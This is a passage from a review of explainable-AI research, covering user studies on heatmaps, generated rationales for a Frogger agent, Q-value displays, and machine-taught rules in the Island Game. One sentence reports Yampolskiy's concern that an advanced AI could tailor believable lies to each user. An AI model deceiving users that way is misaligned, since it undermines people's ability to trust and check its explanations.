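The inspector can check correctness without a recipient by recalculating the score and seeing whether the letter gives the reason that led to the refusal. Checking presentation and content requires recipients, so he can ask representative applicants to read the letter, then give them a new case to see whether they understood it. If the letter fails, he can tell the lender whether to change the typeface, the choice of reasons or a false statement.

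Leue and colleagues define an explanation as provably correct information that measurably contributes to a representative's understanding, in a given context and for a given goal. Contributing to understanding is easier than producing it, which Bohlender and Köhl require, but provable correctness is much harder to achieve. Leue and colleagues think it is achievable because they have in mind systems that engineers build from explicit models, though they admit that models of a system's surroundings simplify reality. For a trained network with millions of weights, engineers usually have no such model from which to derive the reasons for a decision.

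The revised definition also appears to exclude Páez's subway map. One way to reconcile the two is to require proof only of the claims in an explanation. Passengers use the map to see the order of the stations, not the distances between them, so the distorted distances don't make it incorrect. Leue and colleagues do not discuss this case. They apply their requirements to two invented scenarios about a traffic management system, one with a commuter and one with an ambulance driver, so their paper contains no evidence about how real inspectors or recipients would fare.

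### Accurate explanations that nobody can follow

Some decisions may have no accurate explanation that any group of people could follow. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this will be true of some decisions by superintelligent systems. He grants that simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that nobody can give an explanation of certain decisions that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

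His example is a mortgage program that feeds a hundred facts about an applicant into a neural network. Listing all hundred with the network's weights would be accurate but not very useful. Naming only the one or two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and could have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as lossless compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string and still let us recover the original. He concludes that some decisions have no shorter exact explanation.

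Yampolskiy makes a separate argument from the limits of human ability. People hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and universities use entrance tests because some subjects demand more ability than others. Adults give a five-year-old a simplified account of where babies come from, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human to be at least as wide as the one between adult and child. A concept that required an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high.

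Yampolskiy's compression argument shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but not that the decisions of any actual AI are among them. The IQ figure is also weak evidence, because IQ compares people with one another and does not measure how difficult a concept is. His broadest conclusion, that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, doesn't fit his own example of a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in 12 moves, which a strong player could follow. His more modest claim, that nobody could take in an exact account of every calculation in a large network, is convincing.

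The best reply is that people rarely need one. Fleisher, responding to other critics, points out that understanding comes in degrees. A climate scientist can explain to a layperson that higher temperatures and drought have made wildfires more frequent. The layperson then has some real understanding, though much less than the scientist.

The same is possible with a hundred facts about a borrower. Suppose that an applicant's two most important facts put her 6 points above the threshold, and each of the other 98 takes off 0.1 points. Those deductions total 9.8 points, so she ends up 3.8 points below the threshold. An explanation that mentioned only the two main facts would suggest that she had been approved, which is Yampolskiy's point. But the lender could write that many small deductions outweighed her two main strengths, and that $4,000 more income, worth 4 points, would have been enough.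 That explanation is true and she can use it, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the 98 facts.

An incomplete explanation can also expose a fault. Fleisher describes a program that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. Researchers applied LIME, a method that changes parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. LIME showed that the program was responding to snow in the background. The researchers did not need to understand all the program's weights to see that it would fail on other pictures.

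This reply does not help when the omitted detail is the one that matters. Yampolskiy also fears that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to each user's mental capacity. A recipient can't rule this out by reading more carefully, so someone with access to the system would have to check the explanation.

### Perception, comprehension and interpretation

If a recipient fails to understand an explanation, the designer needs to know where the difficulty arose. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model for this, Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE). It divides understanding into three steps and pairs each step with a property of the explanation that supports it.

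The recipient has to perceive the parts of the explanation, which depends on its legibility. Pale yellow on a white background, for example, is hard to see. She also has to comprehend how the parts fit together, which depends on readability. A decision tree with more than 20 nested branches would overwhelm her. Finally, she has to interpret what the explanation shows about the model. A sentence such as "the output reflects patterns in the input" is legible and readable but gives her nothing to interpret. Labarta and colleagues call this last property interpretability, but Doran, Schulz and Besold used the word differently.

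They illustrate the steps with a heatmap, a picture whose colours show how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. In the example, a model has labelled a photograph as a tench, a kind of fish, and a viewer's attention goes to a red region in the centre of the heatmap. She uses her knowledge of heatmaps to interpret the colour, and her knowledge of the model and the data to work out what the model responded to.

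CUE lists four influences on this process: the display, the person's goals, her knowledge of charts and similar conventions, and her knowledge of the subject. It omits eyesight and working memory. Labarta and colleagues allow the recipient's knowledge to affect understandability, but they also call it an inherent property of the explanation, which fits poorly with the definitions above. Their experiment, however, was about what recipients could see.

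### The heatmap experiment

In March 2025, Labarta and colleagues recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Seventy-eight reported a visual impairment, of whom 55 were colour-blind and 23 had low vision or another impairment. Two thirds of all participants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 394 said they had at least some experience with explainable AI.

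Each participant looked at 16 images with heatmaps. The heatmaps came from one of three methods, LIME, Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation. All participants saw three colour maps: BWR, which runs from blue through white to red; Coolwarm, another common scheme; and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. For each image, participants judged whether the AI's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their mental effort and how efficiently they could work with the heatmap.

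On average, they judged 51.4% of the predictions correctly, barely better than chance. The visually impaired participants did about as well as the others with every colour map, but they reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency. The table gives the size of these gaps as a rank-biserial correlation. A value of 0.30 means that if we paired every unimpaired participant with every impaired one, the share of pairs in which the unimpaired person has the better result would be 30 percentage points higher than the share in which the impaired person does.

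| Colour map | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 | −0.20 |

All the gaps in confidence, effort and efficiency were statistically significant, and none of those in accuracy were.

The gaps were wider with Cividis, the accessible colour map, than with BWR, though narrower than with Coolwarm. Labarta and colleagues conclude that Cividis made the disparities worse than BWR did, but they report no test of whether the gaps differ between colour maps. A gap can also widen because unimpaired people find a colour map easier, without impaired people finding it any harder. The published comparisons do not separate these possibilities, so we can't tell whether Cividis helped the people it was designed for.

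Some of the p-values that Labarta and colleagues report also do not match their group sizes, which they give as 377 and 78 for every colour map. With groups that large, the confidence gap for Cividis would have a p-value far below one in a million, but they report 0.0016. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm fit groups about a quarter of the stated size, while those for BWR fit the full groups. If fewer people contributed to the Cividis and Coolwarm results, the comparison between colour maps is less certain than it looks.

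The two groups' equal accuracy is weak evidence that they understood the heatmaps equally well. Participants gave the same answer, presumably that the prediction was correct, in about 70% of the cases where that answer was right and 67% of those where it was wrong. They could barely tell the two kinds of case apart, so the colour map had little chance to affect their accuracy. Their confidence still averaged 73%, an example of people feeling that they understand when they don't. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the task, the heatmap format or the explanation methods may be responsible for the poor performance, and they note that they did not separate understandability from faithfulness. Participants could have read a heatmap correctly and still answered wrongly because it marked the wrong regions.

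The experiment supports the claim that people with visual impairments found heatmaps harder to use and felt less sure of their answers. Labarta and colleagues go further and say that the results validate CUE, because difficulties in perception led to strain at the later steps. But they measured perception by effort and comprehension by confidence, and a person can strain over an image she sees well or feel confident about one she has misread. In a more direct test, participants would point to the region that the heatmap marks most strongly, then say what its colour means, and only then judge the model's prediction.

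## Agents that give reasons in plain words, judged by people with and without AI training

People can understand a sentence such as "I moved left to get onto the next log" without a key, whereas to read a heatmap they have to know what its colours stand for. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce sentences like this for the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog must get past traffic and then cross a river on floating logs.

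Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences rationales. In their sense, a rationale justifies an action the way a human would and need not report how the agent chose it, whereas Doran, Schulz and Besold used the word for the machine's actual reasons. They chose this deliberately, arguing that people explain themselves well enough by giving plausible motives, even when they have no conscious access to the process behind their decision. Sentences are also quick to generate and easy for non-experts to follow. For anything deeper, Ehsan and colleagues expect designers to add another kind of explanation.

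### From players' speech to generated sentences

No collection of explained Frogger moves existed, so the researchers made one. They had 60 people play a modified version of the game that paused for ten seconds after every move and switched on the microphone. The player explained the move aloud, software transcribed the words, and the player could correct the text. After the game, players watched a replay and could edit each explanation again. This produced more than 2,000 moves with explanations.

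The network then learned to translate game situations into English. Its input is a string of symbols for the objects on the board, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. One half of the network encodes this string, and the other half turns the result into a sentence word by word, giving more weight to some parts of the input than others.

The network's input includes the board and the move, but not any calculations an agent might have used to pick it. The network would therefore treat the same move on the same board identically whether a trained program, a person or a coin toss had chosen it. In the user studies, human players made all the moves, so the sentences could not have described a program's reasons.

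Ehsan and colleagues built two versions. The focused-view version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and produced short explanations of the immediate situation. Its explanation for one move to the right was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete-view version received the whole board, with a fifth of the squares randomly overwritten during training so that the network would not learn coincidental patterns. Its explanations were more detailed and covered what might happen later. Its explanation for the same move was that the frog would be nearer the centre and have more time to react to cars from either side.

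The complete-view network's explanations could cite things that the program playing the game had not seen, and readers could not have noticed. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a program can learn to play Frogger well while seeing only a limited window of the board. If the complete-view network explained such a program's moves, it could mention a distant log outside that window.

### How people judged the Frogger sentences

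In the first study, 128 people watched five videos, each showing one move with three explanations. The first explanation came from the network (half the participants saw the short kind, half the fuller kind). The second was picked at random from the players' explanations, and the third was the human explanation that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale for whether it gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human-made, justified the action and helped them understand the action.

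Both versions of the network beat the random explanations on all four ratings, by an estimated 1.9 points, and the human explanations chosen by the researchers scored highest. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random explanations were easy to beat, since a sentence about a truck makes no sense when the frog is on a log. The same human explanations scored lower beside the fuller sentences than beside the short ones, so an explanation's score also depends on the explanations shown with it.

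Another 65 people compared the short and fuller sentences directly. The table shows how many preferred each.

| Question | Short | Fuller |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

One participant wanted to use the explanations to learn the agent's plans and catch mistakes before they happened. Another expected to find the faulty step in the agent's reasoning and fix it. The explanations could not support either use. A mistaken explanation might come from a fault in the translation network while the agent was working perfectly, and correcting the explanation would not change how the agent plays.

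### Three robots that made the same moves

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) also found hints in the participants' comments that people with technical knowledge of computing perceived the explanations differently from people without it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Who in XAI* with 96 students taking an undergraduate AI course and 83 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They used a knowledge test and questions about experience to make sure that the students knew some AI and the workers knew neither AI nor programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

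Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The same program controlled all three robots. For every situation it had learned a number for each possible action, its Q-value, which estimates how much future reward the action will bring. The program takes the action with the highest Q-value. The robots moved identically and differed only in the text on the screen:

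- The reasons robot displayed a justification in everyday English, which a translation network like the one for Frogger had generated.
- The announcing robot displayed only the action, such as "I will move right".
- The numbers robot displayed the Q-values, without any indication of what they were or which action each belonged to.

After watching each robot succeed and fail, participants ranked the three on five questions, with no ties allowed. In the table, ">" marks a statistically significant preference and "=" marks no significant preference.

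| Question | AI students | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | reasons > announcing > numbers | reasons = announcing > numbers |
| Confidence in its ability | reasons > announcing = numbers | reasons = announcing > numbers |
| Intelligence | reasons > numbers > announcing | no preferences |
| Friendliness | reasons > announcing > numbers | reasons > announcing > numbers |
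| Deserves a second chance | reasons > announcing = numbers | reasons = announcing > numbers |

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer justifications in natural language. The students with AI training clearly did, but people without it preferred the reasons robot to the announcing robot only for friendliness. The evidence that this second group prefers words to numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prefers reasons to plain announcements.

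Across all five questions, the students' odds of giving the numbers robot a higher rank were 2.15 times those of the other group, and for understandability alone they were almost nine times as high. For intelligence, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot, but the students ranked the announcing robot lower. The students judged numbers more intelligent than announcements, perhaps as much because they thought poorly of announcements as because they admired numbers.

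The program chose by comparing numbers, so of the three displays, the one with those numbers came closest to showing how it did so. The two groups combined ranked the robot that displayed the numbers lowest.

### What each group read into numbers and prose

Participants also explained their rankings in writing. Many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot followed an algorithm, and therefore a sound method, even when they couldn't work out what the numbers meant. A few realised that each number belonged to an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest one, and fewer still guessed that the numbers had to do with rewards. Many expected the numbers to help them debug the robot if it failed.

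Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, because a Q-value shows which action the robot preferred but not why. This criticism seems partly unfair to the students, who had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method that produced the numbers. One of them claimed only that the numbers would be the most useful display for debugging if one understood them. An engineer with labelled Q-values from several runs could find the square where the program overvalues a step towards the lava. The students were less justified in inferring that the robot that gave numbers was more capable, since they had watched all three robots succeed and fail with the same moves.

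Some people without AI training reached a similar opinion for different reasons. One called the numbers robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand, and others associated numbers with precision. But most found the numbers useless for understanding the robot. They valued the announcements more than the designers had intended, because an announcement that matched the movement reassured them that the robot was working properly. The match was not evidence of this, because the robot's action triggered the announcement, so the two matched even when the robot was about to fail.

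Both groups found the robot that gave reasons companionable. Some participants felt as if they were talking through a problem with a friend, and some were rooting for it. Its text also contained jokes, which the other displays did not, so the study can't show how much of the appeal came from the reasons and how much from the humour.

Ehsan and colleagues did not mean to mislead anyone with the numbers, but *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, warns that others might do so deliberately. A company could display manipulated figures to win trust, and the study suggests that some AI students would be as vulnerable as people who had never programmed.

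### Why people read machine reasons as human ones

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, offer an account of how participants arrived at such readings. Folk concepts of behaviour are the everyday concepts people use to make sense of what others do. People apply them widely. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel found that viewers attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes.

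Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the concepts with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it was driving too fast when a bump threw it off the road. They distinguish four parts of the explanation:

- The internal representation is how the car's software represented the world, here as a road with a 50 km/h limit.
- The representation causes are the things that led to this, namely the sign, the camera and the debris.
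- An external cause affected the outcome without affecting the representation. The bump is one, because the software would have misread the sign without it.
- A contrast case shows what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

If an explanation omits one of these parts, recipients tend to fill it in themselves, often by imagining what they would have thought in the same position. Written rationales usually give the internal representation and leave out its causes and the contrast case. If a program classifies a cat in a picture as a carnivore "because it has whiskers", the reader will assume that the program detected the cat's whiskers, when it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers.

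The Frogger sentence about having more time to react has the same gap. A human player who gave that reason would be watching for cars on both sides, so the reader assumes that the agent does too. An agent that had only learned that moving right from that square tends to succeed would also move right on an empty road, which would surprise the reader. The unlabelled numbers left out even more, and participants filled in the rest with whatever they associated with numbers. The students thought of an algorithm they might debug, and some of the others thought of a superior mind.

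Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the recipient a coherent mental model, meaning an idea of the system that further observations do not contradict. They treat faithfulness as helpful but not necessary, so an invented rationale could succeed as long as the expectations it creates keep coming true. It is difficult to know when someone has looked hard enough for contradictions, and they leave that for society or regulators to decide. The Frogger participants watched five videos of single moves, which gave them very little chance to find a contradiction.

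To reduce misreadings, Jacovi and colleagues recommend explanations that include all the relevant parts and let recipients ask about other cases. A fuller Frogger rationale might be "I moved right because a truck was coming from the left, and without the truck I would have gone up". A designer could check this by removing the truck and running the agent again. The Frogger network was not built to answer questions about other cases, and Ehsan and colleagues list its lack of interactivity as a limitation.

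### Ratings without a test of understanding

Neither the Frogger studies nor the robot study tested whether anyone understood the agent. A participant who agrees that a rationale "helped me understand" is reporting a feeling, and the heatmap experiment showed that people can feel fairly confident while answering little better than chance.

Ratings are still good evidence of which explanations people like and which they would want after a mistake. In the robot study's rankings, the students consistently had more confidence in the reasons robot even though all the robots performed identically, so the wording alone must have changed their opinion of its ability. We can't tell how strongly they held this opinion, because ties were not allowed and even a participant who saw no difference had to rank one robot first.

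The researchers could easily have tested understanding by showing participants a new Frogger board and asking what the agent would do next, provided that an actual agent was playing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with an agent that gathers ingredients and follows recipes in a video game. Its researchers randomly assigned 70 people without AI expertise to receive explanations or not, then measured how accurately they recognised the causes of the agent's failures, along with their satisfaction and their trust in the agent. This design can detect participants who like an explanation but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) also measured how accurately 316 people understood explanations about credit applications, but only 11 of them reported extensive knowledge of AI, too few for a useful comparison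 with experts.

### Later comparisons of experts and lay people

More recent work also finds that experience matters, but much of it relies on people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained AI systems' decisions, with and without a language model's written interpretation. The text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and people with the least experience with such explanations gained most. They may have needed the help most, but they were also the least able to notice a mistake in the text. Experienced participants may have had less room to improve if they already rated the charts highly.

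A survey in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) found a similar divide. People with several years of data science experience were generally more confident that they could interpret explanations. Less experienced people were unsure or sceptical that LIME or SHAP, another method for calculating feature contributions, would help them find faults in a system they were building. The experienced group's confidence is weak evidence that they interpret explanations correctly, given how the AI students responded to unlabelled numbers.

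*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Zöller and colleagues, in which 36 people with varied expertise used a system that builds machine learning models automatically. Only the machine learning experts came to understand the learning process better from its explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares how people without expertise in the subject judged an AI's answers, after asking them how well they knew each problem. Those who already knew the solution could check the answer without an explanation. Those who could not solve the problem judged the answer much better when they also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer than when they saw the answer alone. Even among lay users, then, whether an explanation helps can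 depend on how well the person knows the particular problem.

Studies that directly compare how novices and experts respond to the same explanations remain small. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts the same three kinds of explanation, either one after another or together, and measured usability and satisfaction. With only five novices and five experts in each arrangement, it could reliably detect only very large differences. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) had dermatology specialists work on a real medical task and 104 lay people play blackjack, so any difference in how the two groups responded to explanations could be due to their expertise or the task.

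"Expert" also covers several kinds of knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many conflicting results come from differences in what participants know, and asks researchers to report participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis separately. The distinction matters here because the students in the robot study were trained in AI, while medical research mostly compares doctors by clinical expertise. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review of AI assistance in general, found that neither experts nor non-experts consistently benefited more. AI improved both groups' performance about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. But in four of the five studies that measured attitudes, the clinical experts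 trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. An experienced doctor can check an AI's output against her own diagnosis, whereas most of the AI students could recognise the numbers as an algorithm's output but had no way to check them.

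## The Island Game experiments: explanations that help and explanations that harm

The people who rated the Frogger sentences never had to use what they had read. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, had proposed a stricter standard in 1988. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates it as three levels. A weak learner is a program that predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches those rules to a person well enough that they perform better than someone who has only studied the data.

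Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, had already named intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. He believed that people can understand a program only if it falls within a "human window", which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) traces to the brain's limited capacity for computation and storage. That paper also criticises his three levels for covering communication only from the machine to the person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central goal for AI systems that do science, because scientists should not have to accept a discovery on a machine's authority.

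### The first test with people

Muggleton and colleagues, including Besold, took their method from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as how accurately, on average, those people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. This test score is different from the property that Doran, Schulz and Besold call comprehensibility.

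In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read short programs in Prolog, a logic-based programming language they had all studied. Each program defined a family relationship under a meaningless name, and the students answered seven questions about who stood in that relationship to whom. Students who recognised the relationship did better. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 correct answers, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. "Ancestor" was also the hardest of the four relationships, although its program was short. An ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so the reader has to apply the definition repeatedly. The result suggests that a rule's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to use, though the students always met "ancestor" last, when they may have been tired.

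The second experiment tested Michie's standard. Another 43 students worked with an invented chemistry that had the same logical structure as the grandparent relationship. A grandparent is a parent of a parent, and each of those parents can be a mother or a father, so a full definition needs four rules. Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples, had found all four. Of the 22 students who saw only the examples and tried to find the rules themselves, 13 wrote down an answer, and one of those answers was correct.

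The other 21 students in that group answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. They then saw Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a similar test. The remaining 21 students, who received the rules from the start, averaged 4.33.

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 may be partly due to practice, since the students were taking the test for the second time. But the students who had the rules from the start had no such practice, and they still answered 2.57 more questions correctly than those who had only the examples. Muggleton and colleagues left the one successful student out of the averages, but including that student's full marks would have raised the unaided average only to about 2.0.

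Muggleton and colleagues call this the world's first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The result is convincing evidence that such cases exist, but they had picked a relationship they expected people to find hard to discover and easy to apply. The students also had a good background in logic and Prolog, so the result is weak evidence of how other people would cope with learned rules.

### Explanatory effect

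Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a machine's rules could also make people worse at a task. They measure this by the explanatory effect:

explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after learning without it

The two figures come from separate groups, both tested without help. If people who studied an explanation get 70% of new cases right and people who learned from examples alone get 60%, the effect is 10 percentage points and the explanation is beneficial. If the figures are reversed, the effect is −10 points and the explanation is harmful. An explanation that people enjoy but learn nothing from has an effect of zero. The invented chemistry rules had an effect of about 37 points, comparing students who received them from the start with students who had only the examples.

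### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation can help only within a "cognitive window". The explanation must be simple enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. They give a formula for each condition.

The formula for learning treats the learner as someone searching through all the sets of rules that might be correct. Each rule, or clause, states that something is true if certain conditions hold. Suppose there are m templates for clauses, each with a place for one conclusion and places for up to j conditions, and p concepts to put in those places. A single clause can then take at most m × p^(1+j) forms, and a set of n clauses can take at most

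B = m^n p^((1+j)n)

forms. If n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can comprehend, B is the largest search the group can manage. Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation does harm if it belongs to a larger search space than this.

In the experiment, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so one clause had 4 × 2^3 = 32 possible forms. Two clauses had 32^2 = 1,024, four had 1,048,576 and seven had about 3.4 × 10^10. Because m, p and j stayed the same, search spaces could be compared by counting clauses. The full formula would be needed only to compare explanations that used different templates or concepts.

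For the effort of applying a rule, Ai and colleagues count the symbols that a person would have to keep in mind. A variable costs 1, and a statement costs 1 for its name plus the cost of whatever it contains. A noughts and crosses board therefore costs 10, which is 1 for the name and 1 for each of the nine squares. Working out one move has three parts:

- The question of which board the player can reach from the current one costs 12: 1 for the concept of a move, 10 for the current board and 1 for the unknown next board.
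- The answer costs 21: 1 for the concept of a move and 10 for each of the two boards.
- A marker that the search has succeeded costs 1.

The total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34. This number means little by itself, so Ai and colleagues compare the total for an explained strategy with the total for a basic solution, which uses as few concepts as possible and stands for solving the problem unaided. In noughts and crosses, the basic solution needs only two concepts: which moves are allowed and what a won board looks like. They predict that the explanation will not help if the explained strategy's total is at least as high as the basic solution's.

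Under the conjecture, staying within both limits is necessary for a benefit but does not guarantee one. A short explanation that saves effort could still fail, for example because the recipient doesn't know a word in it.

### How the concept of a pair saves effort

The explanations came from MIPlain, a program that learned rules for winning at noughts and crosses. It had one concept that the basic solution lacks, the pair, which is two marks of the same player in a line whose third square is empty.

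Suppose X holds the top left and bottom right corners, O holds the centre and the top right corner, and it is X's turn. Without the concept of a pair, X might have to consider five moves and four replies to each, then look for a winning move on each of the 20 resulting boards. MIPlain's rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none, so X only has to count the pairs on five boards. Taking the bottom left corner blocks O's pair on the diagonal. It also gives X two pairs, one down the left side and one along the bottom, and O can block only one of them.

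When X can win in one move, using pairs saves the player no work. MIPlain's rule for this case is to make a move that produces a won board, which an unaided player would look for anyway.

The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, compared with two for a win in two moves and one for an immediate win. X must make exactly one pair, which O has to block, leaving a board from which X can win in two moves.

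The formula probably overstates how much effort pairs save. Ai and colleagues count the statement that X has two pairs but not the work of finding them, which requires a person to check as many as eight lines on every board.

### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, with students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers suspected that the adults knew the game too well to improve much, and that the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils.

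They therefore designed the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Two players take turns to occupy nine territories, three on each of three islands. Each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses have become islands, and the other five have become resources. A player who doesn't notice this can't easily use what she knows about the original game.

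After learning the rules and playing a practice game against a computer that moved at random, participants chose the best move in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and finding out which was right. The machine-aided group also received explanations, in words and pictures, of why the right move led to a win and what was wrong with the other one. The self-learning group saw similar positions without explanations. Both groups then took a test with the original 15 positions rotated and flipped.

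Both groups had also learned what a pair was, so any advantage for the machine-aided group must have come from the explanations of how to use pairs, or from the extra attention those explanations drew to pairs.

Unlike the Frogger rationales, these explanations described the program's real strategy. The researchers translated MIPlain's rules into English, with some adjustments by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) later used language models to explain a fault-finding strategy, but these explanations gave participants no advantage over self-learning.

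### Better in two moves, worse in three

Ninety people took part through Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues analysed the performance of the 58 whose scores before training were close to the average, 29 in each group. The table shows the results alongside the two conditions of the cognitive window.

| Position | Clauses in the rule | Possible sets of that many clauses | Less effort than solving it unaided? | Effect of the explanations |
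|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | 32 | No | No significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | 2 | 1,024 | Yes | Benefit (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^10 | Yes | Harm (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues estimate that the online participants could learn rules of up to two clauses. The rule for winning in two moves is just short enough, and it spares the player from checking every reply, so it could help. The rule for an immediate win is easy to learn but saves no effort. The rule for winning in three moves would save effort if people could learn it, but it is five clauses over that limit.

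Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of the long rule. An example from noughts and crosses shows how this could happen. X holds the top left corner, O holds the top middle square, and it is X's turn. If X takes the centre, he has a pair on the diagonal, and O must block it by taking the bottom right corner. X can then take the middle square on the left, which gives him two pairs and a certain win. Suppose instead that X remembers only that he should make one pair. He might take the bottom right corner, which also gives him a pair on the diagonal. O blocks it by taking the centre and gains a pair in the middle column. X must block that pair, and he no longer has a forced win.

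A player who had never heard the rule might have tried a few moves in his head and found the centre. The explanation was true, but the player who had heard it remembered only part of it, and that part gave him a reason to stop looking for other moves.

### How far the results support the window

The online sample was the only one of five, counting the three earlier trials, with clear effects. The other Island Game sample consisted of 13 students on a cognitive systems course at the University of Bamberg. Nine of them had middling scores before training, two in the self-learning group and seven in the machine-aided group. Ai and colleagues found no significant effect among these nine, but a comparison with only two people in one group was unlikely to reveal one.

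The analysis covered only the middling scorers, to exclude people who already played too well to improve and people who struggled with the interface. This doesn't favour either of the groups being compared, because the scores came from before the training. But it excluded about a third of the online participants, so we don't know how the explanations affected the best and worst players. For example, a strong player might be able to learn all seven clauses, and a weak one might find even two too many.

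The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of help in one respect. Ai and colleagues tested three kinds of position, so the simplest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harm result meets that threshold. However, they describe the harm as a fall in the machine-aided group's performance after the explanations, and they do not make clear whether p = 0.005 compares that group with its own earlier scores or with the self-learning group. Their definition of a harmful explanation requires a comparison with the self-learning group.

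The lack of benefit for immediate wins only weakly supports the window, because a small benefit can easily go undetected in groups of 29, and a task that most people find easy leaves little room for improvement.

The estimate of how many clauses people can manage came from the same experiment. After the test, 30 of the online participants and all 13 students wrote down why they had chosen certain moves. For wins in three moves, few online participants correctly described more than one of the conditions about pairs, and few students described more than two. Ai and colleagues took this to mean that the online participants could manage two clauses and the students four. They then explained the harm by pointing out that seven clauses is more than either group could manage. To test the window properly, they would need to estimate the limit beforehand, preferably with a different task, and then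 predict which explanations would do harm.

Written descriptions are also an uncertain measure of what people have learned, since someone may play a strategy well without being able to put it into words. There is some evidence that people who describe a strategy well also play it well. For immediate wins, online participants who described their strategy well had chosen the right move in at least 89% of cases, compared with 42% or less for those who described it poorly. But nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of how to win in three moves.

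The theory also has a gap, because Ai and colleagues define the limit as the number of clauses that everyone in a group can comprehend but measure harm by the group's average. Suppose nine people in a group of ten learn a rule and improve by 20 percentage points, while the tenth is confused by it and gets 20 points worse. The rule exceeds the group's limit, yet the average improves by 16 points. A limit for each person would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to measure each person's ability.

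### Teaching one step at a time

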